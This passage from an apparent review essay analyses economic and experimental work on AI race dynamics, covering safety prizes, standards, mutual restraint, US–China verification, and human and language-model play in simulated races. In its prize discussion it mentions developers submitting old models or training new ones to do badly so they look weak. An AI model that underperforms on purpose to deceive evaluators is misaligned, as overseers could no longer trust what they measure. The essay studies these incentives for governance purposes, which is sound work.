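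If κ is below −0.0075, developers would accept delay even if it made a catastrophe more likely. Delay could have that effect if safety research had stalled while a dangerous model remained in use, because each extra month would add exposure without adding knowledge. If delay kept reducing the risk slightly, the formula would give no point at which developers stopped waiting.

The formula behind these results finds a pace at which a small change gains a developer nothing, but that pace could be its worst choice rather than its best. Checking this requires second-order conditions, and Gan's numerical checks don't cover negative κ. A developer might do better by giving up the prize for lateness and finishing early to get the rest of its money sooner.

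A developer can benefit from waiting even without a policy, because it can learn from a rival's mistakes. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose whether to deploy now or test first and decide later. Suppose their technologies are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. A safe technology earns 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs 100 in liability, and testing catches an unsafe technology 75% of the time. If both firms enter the market, they split it equally, regardless of who entered first.

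If both firms deploy now, each expects to make 10. If both wait, each expects to make about 7. If only one deploys, it expects to make nothing, while its rival watches what happens and expects to make 20. Both therefore wait, even though each would make more if both deployed now. If the first firm to deploy instead kept 90% of the market, both would deploy immediately.

This shows how removing the advantage of being first can make firms wait too long for their own good, though not necessarily for society's. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to the public is large enough, and later benefits don't count for much more than present ones, it is best for society if neither firm deploys in the first period. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, so we can learn little from it about a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

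### If safety earns the prize

A prize for safety would help most if it replaced the prize for speed. In Gan's model, spending 25% of computing power on safety leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe in the race, but 8% if speed no longer affects who wins. The model doesn't include a prize for safety, so these figures apply only if something gets developers to spend that much on safety.

Whoever awards the prize needs to know how capable each developer's best model is, released or not. A developer rewarded for slow progress wants its models to look weak, so it could submit an older model or train a new one to do badly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that adjust their speed as they go, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

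Closer inspection would help with this, but it could also show rivals how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this information can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether competitors learn that they are close or far apart. An inspector could reveal less by reporting only whether a developer qualifies for the prize.

A reward based on release dates is easier to run, but a developer could earn it by holding back a finished AI system while using it in-house. Such a reward also wouldn't match Gan's model, in which a developer "arrives" when it reaches a level of capability, whether or not it has released anything.

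The prize could also go to a developer that was behind anyway. Suppose one developer could finish in January but waits until July to do more safety work, while another can't finish before October. A prize for lateness would go to the second developer, which gave up nothing. To reward restraint, the payer would have to know when each developer could have finished, and every developer would have a reason to claim it could have finished earlier than it really could.

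*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Being behind therefore isn't a good sign of caution, and a prize for coming last could reward the people most inclined to choose unsafe options.

A large enough prize would also attract companies that only want the reward. If a $1 trillion prize went to a developer at random and qualifying cost $10 billion, joining would be worthwhile until there were 100 developers. Having more developers weakens each one's reason to slow down. In the version of Gan's model where developers divide a fixed amount of danger, each of ten developers without a contest would demand a hazard reduction of 0.025 to delay another month, compared with 0.0075 for each of three.

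If only companies with frontier models could qualify for the prize, newcomers would have to build dangerous models to enter. With an easier requirement, the payer would also pay companies that were never going to be dangerous. Limiting the prize to today's developers would avoid both problems, but it would reward the companies that raced hardest to reach the frontier.

### Minimum standards and compulsory delays

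A minimum safety standard avoids some of these problems because each developer only has to pass it, so nobody has to decide which one is slowest or safest. Qi compares such a standard with a compulsory delay in a model of two firms deciding when to release an AI system. The longer a firm works on its system, the better and safer it becomes, but the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market.

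In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70% of the market and time is in arbitrary units. Without rules, the firms release at 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, because firms pay for the harm but still gain by being first. A minimum standard can delay it to 2.64, because a firm that finishes early can't sell a system that fails the standard.

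Qi also claims that compulsory delays backfire. Suppose firms must announce that a system is finished, stop working on it, and wait before releasing it. Qi argues that they would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. They would release the system at the same time as before, but it would be worse because they had spent less time working on it.

The paper's own algebra doesn't support the claim that a wait would make firms announce earlier. A wait of length Δ multiplies the payoffs of both the leader and the follower by e^(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate. That factor cancels out when a firm compares leading with following, so the firm has no reason to announce earlier. With a wait of 0.19, the firms would still finish at 0.38 and would release the same system at 0.57. By Qi's measure, welfare would be slightly higher than with no rule, because a system released at that quality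 does more harm than good and the wait delays that harm.

Qi accepts that a delay would improve the system if firms could keep working on it while they waited. So the paper gives no good reason to think delays make systems worse, but its argument that a standard can do more than a delay still holds within the model.

That argument assumes a regulator can measure safety well enough to set the standard at the right level. Qi notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice. The model also assumes that systems become less harmful as they get better, but the main worry about frontier AI is that more capable models may be more dangerous. Qi's standard delays release without slowing development, because a firm meets it by developing its system further.

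## When rivals at home and abroad would slow down together

Rivals might slow down without a government forcing them to. If both fear a catastrophe, each may go slowly as long as the other does, knowing that speeding up would restart the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would do this.

### How the threat of a race can hold firms back

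Each firm can change its speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. If both improve equally, both earn more.

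The outcome depends on the danger. To illustrate, suppose safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, so half speed is the safe pace. Suppose also that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both keep to the safe pace.

| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level | What the firms do | Why |
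|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | The extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs |
| 5% to 10% | Race or keep to the safe pace | Both prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to |
| Above 10% | Keep to the safe pace | A leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced |

In the middle row, a threat can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that always races. For the same reason, a firm can't end a race by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

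Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of full speed, firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace, and the thresholds in the table would fall to 2.5% and 5%. In Gan's model, racing developers respond to more safety work by speeding up, but they set their speed at the start, so they can't make their restraint depend on a rival's.

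When profits grow quickly, it takes a much greater danger to make firms slow down. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, they would prefer the safe pace only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 29% a year. This is discouraging for frontier AI, where revenue can grow very fast. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to other people.

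### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model comes out. A cheating firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

With the same illustrative numbers and a discount rate of 12% a year, the firms can sustain restraint despite a gap of about three years between development and release if the yearly risk is 6%, but only about seven months if it is 5.2%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Below 5%, the firms race no matter how open they are.

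In the model, a hidden AI system earns its owner nothing before release. This probably understates the problem, because real developers use unreleased systems to build better ones, which makes a secret lead worth more to them. This is also an argument against delaying releases without inspecting developers' internal work, since a compulsory delay gives each developer longer to get ahead unseen and makes it harder for the others to trust that everyone is going slowly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could help by revealing progress before release.

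### Warnings that make rivals speed up

A developer that finds evidence of danger could share it in the hope that everyone will slow down. But its rivals may suspect it of exaggerating, because it would benefit if they slowed down and it didn't.

In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two developers each have a private warning system. They decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. They fear losing their place in the race, so they demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning may not get them to act together. If one shares only its most alarming evidence, the other learns to distrust what it receives, which makes joint action harder. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the danger itself, but by then the rival may have almost the same dangerous capability. The earliest warnings, which would leave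 the most time to act, may therefore be the hardest to believe.

A warning can backfire even when everyone believes it. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a developer that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. The proof makes speeding up look riskier to a rival, but it also suggests that the developer is ahead, which gives the rival a reason to catch up.

Suppose that advanced developers make 60% of the dangerous findings, and that a rival speeds up after a warning if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the sender is advanced. The rival's acceleration costs an advanced sender 10 and a less advanced one 4. A warning is worth 7.4 to its sender and costs anywhere from 0 to 30 to prepare. Ding's formulas then give these results:

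| Value of a warning to its sender | Findings that advanced developers report | Findings that other developers report | Warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 8% | 18% | 50% |
| 11.1, with an added reward | 12% | 27% | 75% |

Advanced developers stay silent more often because they have more to lose. A reward for reporting increases the number of warnings by 50%, but the rival also speeds up after more of them.

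Warnings can still reduce the danger overall, because they let other people fix the flaws a model has found. Ding shows that they always do if a developer's only reason to warn is to lower its own risk from a shared accident, since it wouldn't issue a warning that left it in more danger. An outside reward removes that guarantee, because the developer might then issue a harmful warning for the money. Ding also finds that letting developers report confidentially, as well as warn publicly, can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

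It is hard to tell how often this happens. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a programme it had run since February to give trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence that developers react to news of progress is clearer. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

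### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer could also slow down without waiting for its rivals to agree. Gan tests this in the model with three racing developers. One cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the share the best common rule would set. The other two cut theirs only to 35%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the restrained share |
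|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one developer's restraint reduces risk 27% as much as the common rule does. The rivals slow down a little because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. By Gan's formula, another month's lead adds about 2.25% to a rival's expected payoff, compared with 2.5% in the three-way race.

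Rivals could also respond by speeding up. If one of three developers holds back slightly, the other two slow down when the prize for leading is worth more than three times the business that each developer keeps anyway, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so a small act of restraint by one developer has almost no effect on the others.

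If we put Gan's figures into the payoff formula, a developer that stops racing cuts its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, because it faces less danger and less competition. Every developer would therefore prefer that one of the others stop racing.

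Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a believable promise by one firm to go slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. But it is hard to make such a promise believable. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge wouldn't last, because the developer would gain by speeding up again. A promise enforced by law or inspectors would be stronger, but if the government can enforce a limit on one developer, it could do far more good by enforcing it on all three.

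### The objection about China

A rule common to developers in the United States would still not bind developers in China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making this objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". The White House Accord later that month set no limit on the companies' speed.

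*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts other officials making the same case. Vice President JD Vance worried that a country that paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "speed wins", and that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to outrace China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The worry is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind it everywhere.

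One reply is that faster American development also speeds up Chinese development. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI knowledge leaks easily. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model. Developers also train models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could also steal a model, and if American developers slowed down, the models available to steal would be less advanced.

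This reply is a strong argument against the idea that speed gives a lasting lead, but it doesn't show that slowing down is safe. A follower that copies half of what it needs develops the other half itself, and will keep advancing if the leader stops. Arbel and Tokson also accept that some leads have lasted decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. They think AI is different because its methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. They are less sure about AI that improves itself, which could turn a short lead into a long one, although they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the effect.

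### How much room a lead leaves

The other question is how long the leading country could slow down before losing its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying. The copying slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

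months to catch up = ln(1 + copying ÷ own research) ÷ c

Here c is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The other two terms are the follower's monthly progress from each source when the leader stops.

Suppose the leader stops when the follower is 100 points behind. Copying closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, so it seems to be six months behind. But after six months the gap is still 31 points, and the follower is gaining only 7.5 points a month. It catches up 12 months after the leader stops.

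Those 6 and 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgment of a plausible race. Gan chose the amount of copying to fit them. In the full model, the follower then gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, so the 81% isn't a measurement of how much Chinese developers copy. If the follower instead kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in about six months.

The lead gives the United States some room, but much less than Gan's best common rule would use. Under that rule's research share of 0.06%, the follower would overtake after about 13.6 months. Some milder limits might also increase the danger to the world:

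| What the leading country does | What the follower does | Chance of catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 80% |
| Adopts a risk cap | Races | 97% |
| Adopts a waiting period before new models do AI research | Races | 87% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | Races | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | Races | 29% |
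| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | Does the same | 27% |
| Pauses for 24 months but continues safety research | Does the same | 7% |

The risk cap and the waiting period both lower the danger from the leader's own AI. But they mostly slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to build AI that is just as powerful but less safe. This is a serious objection to relying on either rule alone, and the AI Futures Project has proposed both. The limits on computing power do better partly because they slow the leader earlier.

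The table assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period, for instance because its AI can defend against the other's. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, not 7%. Almost all of the pause's benefit therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test in advance.

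A government can also lengthen its lead without speeding up. If better security halved the rate of copying, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. If chip controls slowed the follower's own research by a quarter, it would need 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be, so the comparison doesn't show which is more worth pursuing. But it supports Arbel and Tokson's point about theft, because a country that protects its models can move more slowly and still keep its lead.

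### When restraint is in both countries' interest

The China objection usually assumes that China will race whatever the United States does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and the risk that people lose control of the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would.

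Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model at RAND that shows when this is true. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer the same cost from the extra danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has less than an even chance of being first. Both can hold back, with neither tempted to cheat, if

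cost of the danger > (50% − the slower country's chance of being first) × (value of being first − value of being second)

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. Mutual restraint is then stable if the danger from racing costs each country more than 20. If it costs 30, each country gets 60 when both hold back, and a country that cheats gets 50, so neither gains by cheating. But if both are already racing, each gets 30, and a country that slows down alone gets only 10. The race is therefore stable too, and the countries need a way to slow down together. If the danger costs only 10, each still gets 60 when both hold back, but a country that cheats gets 70, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

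This result depends partly on the assumption that one racing country is just as dangerous as two, so a country whose rival is racing can't make itself any safer by slowing down. A second racing country seems likely to add to the danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile even when the loss from the danger is only 10. Suppose that in each round when AGI doesn't arrive, a country earns 5 from existing AI if both hold back, 4 if both race, and 6 if it cheats while the other holds back. Once either cheats, both race in every later round. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is worth 105 in total and cheating about 90. When the chance is 80%, holding back is worth about 61 and cheating about 67. In this example, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance passes 50% a round,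 because the cheat may win before its rival can punish it. If AGI is getting close, countries would do better to agree early.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. They dispute the American Enterprise Institute's argument that a US moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

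In the model, each country pauses or races. A country that pauses is perfectly safe if it wins, and a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and the question is how bad a catastrophe would have to be, on the same scale, before each country preferred to pause. For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give:

| Conditions | Pause if the other pauses | Pause whatever the other does |
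|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser of a safe race still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but speed decides the race less reliably | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between a row's two figures, either a joint pause or a race can last, so the outcome depends on trust. Above the second figure, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. If human extinction is a real possibility, 8.9 times the value of victory isn't absurdly high.

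A large gap between the countries makes a pause easier for the leader and harder for the follower. If the leader would win about 95% of the time with both at the same pace, and the winner takes everything, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. But the follower then races unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good. American officials fear this situation, and the model doesn't rule it out.

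"Moratorium" is also too strong a word for what the model describes. When the two countries pause, there is still a winner with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might end with no safe way to build superintelligence, or might postpone its benefits for decades. Either outcome would make pausing less attractive than it is in the model.

Roussel and colleagues think that countries are coming to see a catastrophe as more harmful. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and polls, such as one in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office. Polls of Americans also don't measure the views of China's leaders, who would have to share the concern for a joint pause to last.

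### How long an agreement could last

Abraham and colleagues stress that any such agreement needs verification, since a country that suspects cheating will want to accelerate. Gan's model of countries shows how reliable that verification must be. In the main example, a country gets 1.0 from a race, 2.5 from an agreement that both obey, and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Obeying the agreement is therefore the better choice if inspectors have more than about a 32% chance of catching a cheat. That threshold is reassuringly low, although at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

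Cheating becomes harder to catch in time as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to notice and must work harder to have the same chance of catching it. After 18.9 months, the inspections needed would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

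Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, it would last 25.5 months, because keeping it would be worth more. A closer rival would shorten the agreement. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost.

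Gan made up the national payoffs and the inspection costs, so the dates are only examples. The model also treats a temporary lead by a follower as decisive. In the main example, if the leader paused for three years and restarted on schedule, it would still finish the takeoff period first.

The general problem still matters for the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause together from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. In the model, the time to catch up shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited new chips could last much longer.

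## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In the models described so far, players calculate their payoffs correctly, but real people may not. In an experiment built to resemble an AI race, participants chose the dangerous option more than half the time, even when winning that way would probably mean losing everything they had earned.

### How people played

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. 340 of them finished. Each got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

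Participants played in anonymous pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had chosen. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points that round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

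The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The danger came at the end. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with a probability of

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe

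The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no risk and kept the points from each round.

The first three columns of results give the average points a player could expect from some simple strategies, and the last column shows what people did from the second round on.

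| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, players mostly chose unsafe, even though players who both stayed safe would have done far better than players who both raced, and neither could have gained by always choosing unsafe.

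Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. The 10% group, which they added later, chose the unsafe option significantly more often than the other two. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the gap may partly reflect the makeup of the groups. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

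The rules may explain some of this indifference to risk. If a rival always chooses unsafe, a player who chooses safe once and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, never faces a setback, and earns about 17 points on average. When the maximum risk is 90%, staying level with the rival earns only 7. Some of the unsafe choices in that group may therefore have come from people who were content to lose the race.

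### How players reacted to each other

Players' choices depended more on what had happened in the race than on the maximum risk. In the researchers' fullest analysis, a player who was level with the rival was more likely to choose unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round. Compared with when both had chosen safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high if only the rival had chosen unsafe and about 2.3 times as high if both had. So unsafe play tended to continue once both players had started it.

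That pattern is weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own underlying tendency to choose unsafe. The 1.8 falls to about 1.3, which is not quite statistically significant, and the 2.3 disappears. Some pairs may have preferred unsafe development throughout, in which case earlier choices would predict later ones even if neither player was reacting to the other.

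The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that players took more risks when they were behind, is also weak. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice of the race. In the estimates for rounds after both had chosen unsafe, leaders were more likely to choose unsafe again.

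Players get ahead by choosing unsafe, so cause and effect are hard to separate here. Reckless players will often be in the lead, which could hide some of the effect of falling behind. The researchers attribute that effect to fear of losing. That's plausible, but a player with no hope of catching up also had a simpler motive, because unsafe choices earned more points and carried no risk for the loser.

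### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, with each model playing against itself. They reported how five of the models responded to the different levels of risk:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
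| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which chose the unsafe option 22% of the time in the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so 33% of the time. Opus almost always chose the unsafe option when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded to the risk much more sharply than people did.

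GPT-5.4-nano's average resembles the human average, but averages don't show how much people differ. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's first five rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play and two covered all of Opus's.

The models were also very easy to steer with prompts. Some prompts described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The boldest description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one, depending on the model. Before the race, the researchers had measured the human participants' attitude to risk with a choice of gambles. This attitude had almost no relationship with unsafe play.

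A model can also choose an action without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model than most in use today. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. Newer models may well do better, but we can't tell from this test whether the seven models in the main comparison understood the game.

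Two of the models, but no people, also played in races of three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, much higher than its average of about 55% in pairs. However, the larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so the extra rivals may not be the cause.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. This resembles the human result, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described a bold executive. Leaders then chose the unsafe option 63% of the time, and players in last place 50%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about equally often in every position. Because behaviour depended so much on the model and the prompt, these races are poor evidence of what companies would do.

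### Penalties, laggards and the size of the prize

A fine might still help with a developer that ignores a 90% chance of losing everything, because it would work differently from the setback in the game. The setback struck only winners, only at the end, and only by chance. A regulator could fine any developer that broke a rule, including one in last place, while the race was still going on. The human results are a reason not to rely on a developer's fear of its own disaster to make it careful, but they are much weaker evidence about fines.

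Neither experiment included a fine for unsafe play or a reward for safe play, although Han and colleagues had simulated both in a similar race. The nearest test of a fine is in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large played a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer earned 4 if the user adopted its product. Making the product safe cost the developer 0.5, and it paid a fine of 1.5 if the product was unsafe and the regulator enforced the rules. If the user would adopt the product either way, the developer earns more on average by making it safe when the chance of enforcement is above one in three.

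Buscemi and colleagues varied the regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer and its cost of enforcement, but not the fine. When users couldn't check the regulator's record, GPT-4o regulators enforced more often if the reward was higher, but GPT-4o developers still made a mixture of safe and unsafe choices. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators both became less cooperative, while Mistral's became less cooperative at first and then recovered. With only one developer there was no race, so the study can't show whether a fine would outweigh the fear of losing to a rival.

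Another possible policy is to help laggards catch up, but its effects on the laggard and the leader would roughly cancel out. If people take risks because they are behind, bringing them closer to the leader should make them more careful, but it also shrinks the leader's lead. By the researchers' estimate from the human experiment, closing the gap by one step would multiply the laggard's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about 0.74 and the leader's by about 1.34.

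Closing the gap between developers might even speed up the race. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment that increased competition by reducing what firms earned when their technology was equally good. Firms that were level then invested more in research, and firms that were behind invested less. The experiment measured investment rather than safety, but it suggests that laggards in a fiercely competitive market may hurry more once they catch up.

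Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment didn't test this because every pair raced for the same prize under the same rules. Eriksen and Kvaløy varied the competition in *No guts, no glory* (2015), using tournaments where the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of people took no risk in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. People took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, and also when they no longer saw what the winners had done.

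This is better evidence for changing the contest than anything in the two AI races, although the players weren't developing a technology. The result about winners' decisions also complicates the case for openness between developers, because people who see a gamble pay off may copy it. But secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

### From players to companies

The biggest difference from the real race is that the game had no hazard externality, meaning that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players raced anyway, and developers have less to deter them because other people would bear some of the harm. But some people who will gamble with their own £2 might not gamble with other people's lives, and the experiment didn't measure how many.

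The players also had two minutes to make each decision, couldn't talk to each other, and knew the exact odds, whereas companies have months, can negotiate, and disagree about the danger. Companies can also learn from experience. Pham and colleagues calculated that in a version of the game where players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most, unsafe play would fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. People playing a single short race didn't behave like that. Companies might come closer if they could survive enough setbacks to learn from them, but they would get no second try after a catastrophe.

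One exercise did include a shared disaster and players from the field. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. If any team deployed unsafe advanced AI, the story ended badly for everyone. In at least 10 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and four sessions were for AI companies.

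The shared danger did not stop teams from racing. Teams playing companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

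These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and decided the results of players' actions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game also gave each team its own conditions for winning, which may have encouraged cheating that a real company would avoid because it could lose customers and its reputation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless report that good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, and were most likely when rivals began building trust years in advance and agreed on rigorous verification.

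## Release records: how regulation delayed models in the EU and the UK

Release dates show how companies have responded to regulation, while experiments can only suggest how they would. The fullest record is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About one release in nine reached the EU late or not at all, usually because of data protection law. This is good evidence that regulation can change when people get a model, but much weaker evidence that it can change when developers build the next one.

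### What GovAI counted

The researchers counted models and features released in the United States that reached the EU or the UK later or not at all, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| Measure | EU | UK |
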